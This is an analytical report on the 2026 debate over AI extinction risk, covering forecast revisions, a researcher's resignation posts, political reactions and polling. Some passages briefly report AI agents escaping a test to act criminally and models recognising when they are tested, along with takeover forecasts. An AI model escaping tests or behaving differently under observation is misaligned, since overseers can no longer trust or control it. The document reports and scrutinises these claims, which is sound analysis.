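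The new forecast spread quickly anyway. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported it to defence readers under a headline about superintelligence "as soon as next year". *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other people's revised forecasts, including Paul Christiano's. He now thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### How much attention a moving date deserves

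It is reasonable to change a forecast, but the changes should go in both directions over time, because forecasters who have already used everything they know can't predict which way new evidence will move them. Lifland's median moved steadily from 2060 to 2031 in about four years, which suggests that he adjusted too little each time. The changes since then look better by that standard.

The size of the revisions is more of a problem for headline writers. Someone who followed only the dates would have heard in April 2025 that AI might overtake us in 2027, the next winter that the danger had been postponed, and in November 2026 that it was coming in 2027 after all. Each time, the forecasters thought much earlier and much later dates were possible. Outlets that publicise a forecast should therefore give the range of dates and the reasons for a revision far more prominence than the year, and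 report later changes as visibly as the original forecast.

The forecasters have earned some attention with their record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with a range of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, including superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He ranked "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts, citing its authors' own estimate that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Earlier that year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put measurable progress at 65%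 of the scenario's pace, which they raised to about 75% in July.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and shares many of the authors' concerns, but anyone can check benchmark scores and company revenues. This record shows that the authors are good at predicting how fast AI improves in the short run, but it can't support the extinction ending. They describe their forecast up to 2026 as substantially better grounded than the rest.

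### Do extinction probabilities mean anything?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) considers where such a number could come from. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of civilisations that built superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no such theory covers AI and society. The remaining source is personal judgement, and we can't tell from people's track records whose judgement about extinction is good, because skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

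Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a figure on the risk of extinction makes speculation look like measurement. They also argue that a government imposing costly restrictions owes citizens who disagree a justification they can examine, and that "some experts feel that it is 10%" isn't one. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Several people replied. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and doesn't require a long series of past cases. This account of probability is correct, but they could accept it and still deny that a state should act on one person's degree of belief. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued that numbers make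 forecasters accountable. This is true of forecasts of AI progress, as the record of "AI 2027" shows, but hardly of forecasts of extinction, because humanity's survival wouldn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if humanity died out.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid the question. A state that leaves AI alone because the risk is speculative is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no better evidence for that than the alarmed have for 10%. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral student who works on models of AI risk suggested starting from the decision instead. A policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than

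p* = C / (r × L)

where C is what the policy costs, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss it might prevent. Say we value the loss at $1,000 trillion and each policy would halve the risk. Compulsory safety tests that cost $100 billion are worthwhile if the probability is above 0.02%. A halt to AI development that costs $100 trillion in lost growth and medicine needs a probability above 20%.

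The figures are invented, and a larger value for L would lower both thresholds, so a calculation like this shouldn't settle the matter alone. But it shows where Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The tests are justified whether the risk is 1% or 15%, while the case for a halt depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. The petition asks for something much closer to a halt than to the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as nearly certain, which would easily justify a halt, but near certainty needs stronger evidence than an estimate of 15% does.

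## The resignation of Jacob Coxon in September 2026

Jacob Coxon brought the risk of extinction to public attention with seven short posts on X, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had used a book and the AI Futures Project a long scenario. On the evening of 8 September 2026, the 27-year-old researcher announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and by the next day the announcement had more than 110 million views. In the posts, he mostly reported what people inside the AI companies believe and made little attempt to argue that AI will kill people.

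### The seven posts

In his first post, Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. In the second post, he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. The line news reports repeated most came from the third post, where he wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

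In later posts, which got less attention, Coxon tried to explain why anyone who believed this would carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic have, but expect nobody else to act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He called this a gamble that no private company should take on its own. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more viable. Preventing a global race, he wrote, might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. He ended by urging researchers at the companies to consider calling for different conditions.

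The third and fourth posts are hard to reconcile. If many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, they can hardly be among those who earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone. Some reports also made the accusation sound broader than it was. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under.

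### Four months at Anthropic

Accounts of Coxon's career conflict, partly because his own summary was ambiguous. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which could be read as three years at each. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Coxon had spent over two years at OpenAI and about three years at the two companies combined. Together, these figures indicate that he spent about three years at the two companies, with only the last four months at Anthropic.

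Marcus defended Coxon's record even though he rejects Coxon's prediction. He complained of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and suspected they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee, and found no real evidence in a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative.

More sympathetic coverage also contained errors. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former "safety researcher". He had worked on pretraining research, which mostly makes models more capable, and had not claimed to specialise in safety.

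Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before their first shares vest, and Coxon left after four, so he left with no vested shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still holds equity in OpenAI. Since he also accused OpenAI of recklessness, his warning is more likely to hurt that investment than to help it.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This is much milder than "neither company is acting responsibly". Perhaps he considers the race itself irresponsible, even if a company runs it carefully. Few of the people who saw the first post will have seen the qualification.

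### Colleagues confirm it the same night

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, though Stanciuc dates the reply to the following day. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, which gives the interval. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

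Two more Anthropic researchers replied within about six hours. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team according to Fortune (2026), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Newport, who found these replies more shocking than the resignation, quotes that last phrase, which shorter reports left out. Marks also observed that more senior employees were generally more worried.

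Hubinger only partly confirmed Coxon's warning, because his estimate covers ten years, while Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Someone could consistently put the risk at 10% by 2036 and at 1% by 2030. Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years, which is closer to Coxon's date, but he gave no number and was not writing only about extinction.

All three also work for Anthropic, which has always attracted people who worry about this danger. Their agreement is good evidence that the belief is common among Anthropic's safety researchers, but weaker evidence about other companies. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, a member of OpenAI's safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, but people can want a slowdown for reasons other than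 the risk of extinction.

### What 150 million views are

On 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views, and the interview with Coxon put the figure at 115 million later that day. On 10 September, Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) reported more than 150 million, roughly 25 times the 6.1 million views of Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post.

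The Next Web repeated Bloomberg's figure of 150 million views and Wired's statement that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. The number of views doesn't show how many people saw the posts. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not they read it, and can count the same person more than once. If the average viewer saw the post three times, 150 million views would mean 50 million people, but X doesn't publish that average.

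The count also excludes people who heard about Coxon elsewhere. Forlini noted that Coxon began a media tour the same day and that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts for a local newsroom asked other reporters in a group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse". One anecdote proves little, but when people bring up a subject unprompted, that is a better sign that it is on their minds than view counts are.

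Coxon's television interviews were easy to summarise in opposite ways. He spoke to Anderson Cooper on 9 September. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported his view that people don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. Marcus described the same interview as a warning that humans might not be here in five years. Both summaries can be right, since Coxon was worried about future systems, but they would affect viewers very differently.

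Coxon gave a radio interview the next day, which Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon (2026) published under the title *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026), he compared the development of AI to "Terminator". The comparison probably helped viewers picture what he meant, but a film in which robots hunt people with guns is a poor guide to how researchers think AI would cause human extinction. He appeared on ABC's Sunday programme "This Week" on 13 September.

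### Why this warning spread

Hinton and Leike had far more distinguished careers than Coxon and had given their warnings years earlier. Journalists offered several explanations for the difference in the warnings' reach.

One possible reason for the attention is that Coxon was leaving the industry. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter whose outlet published its own story on the resignation, gave this reason first in a PBS interview carried by TPT. He said that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game", which overlooks the OpenAI shares. Leaving may have made Coxon more credible, but it can't explain why he reached so many more people than Daniel Kokotajlo, who put most of his family's wealth at risk when he left OpenAI.

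Recent incidents are a more likely explanation. The Hugging Face attack had given people an example of AI agents escaping from a test and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, as Forlini put it. Leike had no such example to point to in 2024. Yet the AI employees' joint statement also came soon after the attack, and Lichtenberg counts that statement among the warnings that made less of an impression.

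Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought that the public's fear was new, although Coxon's message was old. It reminded her of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's language models had become sentient. His claim was also a big story, but people are now "far more afraid". Forlini mentioned worries about jobs and about data centres that use a lot of energy. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, gave a hostile version of the same theory, describing Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in "one well-written tweet".

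Public unease probably made people readier to listen, but it grows over months and doesn't explain why one post stood out. Sharma's resignation from the same company only seven months earlier got about a million views. Unlike Sharma, Coxon had colleagues who confirmed what he said. Before most people had heard of him, a serving head of alignment science had publicly agreed with him and added a number. Without that support, the company could have dismissed Coxon as a junior employee with odd opinions, and many reporters would have had only his word for what his colleagues thought.

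The wording may also have mattered. Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but its best-known line, about safety culture losing out to "shiny products", sounds like a dispute over budgets.

Hour-by-hour view counts would help test these explanations. If the post was already spreading just as fast before Hubinger replied, his confirmation can't be the main cause. Chance also plays a large part in what spreads online, because each share shows a post to more people who might share it, so a small early advantage can become an enormous one.

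### Congress reacts

Lawmakers responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the government's AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the American reaction as broader than the reaction to earlier warnings by AI staff, because it included lawmakers who are rarely forceful in debates about AI.

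However, much of the legislation was older than Coxon's posts. Cruz was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Lichtenberg's source for Sanders's plans is a TIME article dated 8 September, and Coxon didn't post until that evening, so Sanders had probably already started. In July, six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits of the most advanced models, according to 정 (2026), in *'재앙적 AI 위험'...美 의회 "규제법 준비" vs 국방부 "과도한 조치*. Coxon gave these politicians a reason to talk about their bills, which is of some help to a bill, but that doesn't mean he caused the legislation.

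Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action while their leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027, if they won. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. The idea had wide support, but Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not yet decided whether to pursue it. This proposal may be the most likely result of Coxon's influence, although another congressman had also pitched the idea in private.

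Some members were unmoved. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still wanted the select committee, partly so that staff would not have to learn about AI themselves.

Emil Michael dismissed talk of catastrophe as a "doom loop" and thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with government could reduce the harms. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models and was moving its classified work to other suppliers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, took the warning as a reason to delay Anthropic's planned share sale until somebody had investigated the "whistleblower" and his claims. An investigator could find out what Anthropic's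 staff believe, but not whether they are right about extinction.

Criticism also came from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending money so quickly.

### The White House lunch of 29 September

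Trump was not persuaded, and in mid-September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He later told the United Nations that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) also reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had described fear of AI as a Chinese psychological operation. Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves, and argued that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

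By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the leading companies to slow down, and 23 states had urged Congress to regulate AI. On 28 September the Future of Life Institute responded to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state, though there is no evidence that Coxon prompted the statement.

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI and technology companies, including Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reported that Trump left with a voluntary accord and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also promised that day never to stifle a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

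Kumar (2026), in *Trump’s AI summit*, set out what the companies had agreed to do:

- They will put safeguards in place so that their systems work as intended, and find and fix problems.
- They will work with independent auditors who assess whether the safeguards are effective.
- They will prevent their systems from getting into other technical systems in unintended ways.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members. He also signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". This makes it harder to use "superintelligence" for what Sanders wants to ban.

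The accord addresses hacking by AI agents rather than extinction. This suggests that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents were its main cause, although the uproar over Coxon may have helped persuade the executives to take part. Johnson first told reporters about the lunch roughly a week after the resignation. Audits might also reduce the risk of extinction, if the companies carry them out. The accord contains nothing like the ban on improving models that Coxon thought might be necessary.

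Marcus told PBS News that the companies' promises were not enough (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A few days later, he predicted that AI would cause human deaths and called for more regulation (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). The best-known critic of Coxon's prediction therefore wanted tighter rules than the White House did.

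### Testimony about beliefs, predictions about the world

Marcus called the posts a "dire warning" in *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026) on the night they appeared. By 10 September he was more careful, writing that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, and that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of it but the rest lay outside his expertise. He added that the media too rarely makes this distinction. He valued the posts for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but rejected the prediction that many viewers took from them.

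Coxon's main claims can be sorted along these lines:

| Claim | Could Coxon know it from his job? | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff believe AI could kill everyone | Yes, about the people he worked with | Three Anthropic colleagues agreed |
| Senior people express more fear in private | Yes | Mainly his word |
| Models recognise when someone is testing them | Yes, from daily work | Researchers can check it |
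| The companies are not acting responsibly | Partly | He gave no specific case, and had seen no compromise at Anthropic |
| Systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Partly, from the trend | Recent attacks by AI agents, though "anything" goes much further |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | No | Arguments that outsiders can read too |

The public deserved to know that AI staff believe the technology could kill everyone, whether or not they are right, just as passengers would want to know that an airline's mechanics refuse to fly. But unlike mechanics who have inspected the aircraft, Coxon's colleagues have no superintelligence to inspect. Coxon was best placed to report what his colleagues believe, and a headline that turns "AI staff believe it could kill us all" into "AI could kill us all" leaves that out.

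Forlini wanted more support even for the claims Coxon could have documented. She complained that his posts were vague and included no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who ignored warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". The criticism is fair where it concerns negligence, because he accused two companies of acting irresponsibly and readers can't check that without a specific case. Confidentiality agreements may have stopped him from publishing documents, but he could have described the kind of decision he objected to.

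Her complaint that Coxon never says what to do about the danger is less fair. She argued in Fortune (2026) that he mainly called on fellow researchers to act, but he also mentioned agreements between companies and a temporary ban, though he explained neither.

### Does building AI make someone an expert on extinction?

The science writer Philip Ball took the criticism further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in the magazine Prospect. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a political scramble, and was dismayed by how little the press had examined where the claims came from. In his view, most coverage assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He cited the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

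The objection is strong. People who pretrain models learn a great deal about data, computing clusters and how abilities improve with scale. But whether an AI system could kill eight billion people also depends on things they don't learn from this work, such as how diseases spread, how armies control their weapons, how quickly people would notice, and what they would do next.

For *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios reporters spoke to dozens of people at the AI companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Axios argued that it would be "reckless not to take them seriously" because they see models that the public hasn't seen. That access is a good reason to listen to them about how capable the next models will be, but not about how a capable model would kill everyone. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger pointed to anything in an unreleased model that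 bears on that question.

Hubinger is harder to dismiss than Coxon because his job is to study whether people can control AI systems. Of everything he wrote that night, his admission that Anthropic had no plan to align a superintelligence falls most clearly within his expertise. It got less attention than his 10% estimate, which is a personal guess about a much bigger question. A reader who fully accepts the admission still has to decide whether anyone will build a superintelligence soon and what an unaligned one would do.

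The objection also applies to the critics. Ball is a writer, Bender studies language and Marcus studies the mind. Marcus told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, but he went further in his headline and promised that it won't happen by 2030, which is also a prediction about the world. If no profession has the expertise to say that the risk is 10%, none can say that it is zero either, so doubts about who is qualified should leave people uncertain rather than reassured.

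Ball's larger claim is that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. His own examples of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's prophecies count against this, because neither man was selling AI. The industry may have made the story far more prominent, and he is right that its reputation for brilliance encourages people to defer to it on subjects it hasn't studied.

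People do not have to defer to Coxon on the whole argument that AI could cause extinction, because it has several steps and different people know about different ones. Coxon can describe how models behave when they recognise a test. Virologists and epidemiologists would need to judge whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, since three years of pretraining research would not help anyone answer that question.

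## What the public believes and what changes its mind

Within about three weeks of Coxon's posts, pollsters had asked Americans in four polls how dangerous they thought AI was, and most of the answers sounded alarmed. The warnings worked only if many people now believe that AI may kill everyone and fewer believed it before. The September polls are useful evidence about what people believe, though weaker than the headlines suggest, and very poor evidence about whether anyone changed their mind.

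### What people said after the resignation

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A reporter could write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans see the danger, depending on which answers are counted. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, used the largest figure, rounded up to two thirds. But Public First asked about risk, not terror, and a single poll can't show the change that "now" implies. When YouGov asked people that spring to pick words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

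The highest figure came from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". International Business Times described all 73% as people who "fear" this in its headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Because the question said "could potentially", someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still truthfully say they are somewhat concerned.

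The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A parent can be very concerned about a child drowning on holiday while knowing that it almost certainly won't happen. Similarly, someone very concerned about extinction may think it likely, or may only think it would be terrible. Pollsters get much lower figures when they ask about likelihood. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Two months earlier, 45% of adults told YouGov they were concerned about the same outcome. The samples differ a little, but much of that gap is probably due to the wording.

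Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. These results are compatible, since someone who worries more about people misusing AI may also worry about AI acting on its own. The CBS finding is about harm to people, which could fall well short of extinction.

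The answers pollsters offer matter just as much when they ask what should be done. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS also found that the public wants to slow AI without stopping it. Campaigners for a halt can quote the 48%, but some of those people would probably have chosen a slowdown if the Politico poll had offered one.

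### One question since 2023

To find out whether belief has changed, we need a question that a pollster has repeated for years. YouGov has one, which asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". YouGov first asked it on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the Pause letter, and again that November. The figure for late 2024 comes from the trade site MarketingProfs.

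| When YouGov asked | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The one-sentence Statement, "AI 2027", Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the petition against superintelligence all appeared between the first and last of these polls. Concern fell, then returned to its April 2023 level, so the polls do not show that three years of extra visibility made Americans more worried about extinction. Concern might have fallen further without the warnings, however, or the Pause letter may have already raised it before YouGov's first poll.

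The 46% doesn't seem to be a result of how the poll was designed. In the first poll, people had already answered questions that mentioned a pause and fears of profound risks, which might have primed them to worry. So YouGov ran another poll the same month that left out those questions and didn't assume AI could end humanity. Again 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible.

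In another variant, YouGov asked 2,177 people in February and March 2026 about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. This figure should have been higher than the one for AI alone, since nuclear weapons are also a technology, but it was four points lower than the AI figure a few weeks later. The difference may be chance, or people may respond to whatever the question brings to mind.

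In a forum thread called *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, one commenter on the 2023 results wrote that people polled about something they know nothing about give answers that don't reflect real belief and are easily swayed, and thought this was true of the whole exercise. That could be true even though the totals are steady. If half the public answered more or less at random, people who switched from "concerned" to "not concerned" would cancel out those who switched the other way. Pollsters would have to question the same people twice to find out whether their answers change.

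### Telling an event from a trend

Concern about extinction rose after "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, but the rise may have been part of a broader turn against AI that had already begun. In YouGov (2025) polling, concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June. The share of people who thought AI's effects on society would be negative had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, and it reached 41% in April and 47% in June.

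A fair test of Coxon's influence would compare answers to the same question, from the same kind of sample, before and after 8 September. It would also include earlier results to show where opinion was already heading. Quinnipiac comes close with a question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in late September.

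In March Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If two polls both have that margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

assuming the other two samples were of similar size. The 11-point rise up to March is therefore almost certainly real, while the two-point fall since then could easily be chance. So the public had soured on AI in daily life well before Coxon resigned, and his warning and everything that followed it made no visible difference.

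That result is a useful check on claims that September transformed public opinion, but it doesn't measure belief in extinction. Someone can expect AI to help with her tax return next week and still fear that it will kill her in ten years. The figure could also have fallen after March and recovered after the resignation, leaving no net change by September.

Other evidence suggests that concern was already rising. Three weeks before the resignation, McClain and Park (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that Americans had grown more worried over the years and that young adults' concern was still climbing. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as several prominent warnings in September. The increase described in its title may have begun long before those warnings,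 though the timing makes it easy for readers to connect the two.

Even a perfect pair of polls from March and September couldn't isolate Coxon's effect, because the Hugging Face attack and the AI employees' joint statement came in between. The best evidence would be a survey already under way on 8 September, so that researchers could compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. Without one, they need surveys that repeat identical questions at short intervals. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put its core AI questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, which provides a good baseline for later surveys. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) repeated that general question on 5 November, but neither it nor Quinnipiac's question about daily life measures whether more people now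 expect extinction.

### Liberals have moved and conservatives haven't

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison on extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In the forum thread about the 2023 poll, one person had guessed that AI extinction risk would eventually, though not inevitably, become a liberal issue, and the figures so far seem to fit that guess.

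It is less clear when the gap opened. In the spring of 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The sample included only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the four-point gap between them could easily be chance. These figures might suggest that most of the divergence came during the summer, but they are broken down by party rather than ideology, and some Democrats are not liberals. The parties had also already differed by nine points on the question about "a technology".

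The size of the divide also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a poll for the Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The parties seem to disagree less about whether AI might be catastrophic than about how serious its risks are overall, though the two sets of figures also use different thresholds, "at least moderate" and "very serious".

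Up to September, conservatives had not become less worried, although we might expect them to when Trump calls the danger a hoax, because people often take their political opinions from leaders they trust. Nearly all the change in opinion was among liberals. They may distrust the technology executives who have become close to Trump, or may have become more negative about AI in general. Some of the change may have happened without persuasion, because the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not exactly those who did in 2023.

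The partisan divide on policy is real but modest. In the Politico poll, Landymore reported, Harris voters preferred a pause to further development by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. A Republican who wants to slow AI down isn't yet defying his own voters, which may matter more to Congress than the percentage who fear extinction.

### Worried when asked

All these figures come from people a pollster had just asked about AI. In the survey Jain presented, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause extinction. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. The other 4% or so who put AI in their top two didn't say extinction was likely, so they presumably care about another effect of AI, such as its effect on jobs.

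The claim in Jain's headline that the 25% "don't care" seems unfair. A voter with two choices may pick rent and health care because those problems are here now, or because they see no candidate offering to do anything about superintelligence. For a politician counting votes, though, the effect is much the same as if these voters didn't care.

Open questions give similar results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without a prompt, people treated AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Internet searches also suggest what people think about unprompted. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Statement came out in May 2023, but from a very low base, and the Bletchley Park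 summit barely affected them. They rose slightly in August 2025, while searches for "AI suicide" rose far more, after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

Extinction is also far from people's main worry about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about AI replacing human jobs. When asked about extinction, people tend to pick other causes first. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

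All these measures of salience predate the summer of 2026, so they could be out of date. Jain argued that opinion can shift quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. He compared this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which was unpopular in advance but, once it happened, hurt Republicans far more than polls had indicated. The Hugging Face attack came seven weeks after his survey ended. If 6% has since become 15%, the warnings and the attack together have changed politics in a way that a question about "concern" would not measure.

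### Which messages move people?

An opinion poll can show who is worried but rarely why. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of the public. Learning about AI may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Researchers can learn more about why people worry by choosing which messages they see. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run experiments on whether extinction warnings distract people from other harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act.

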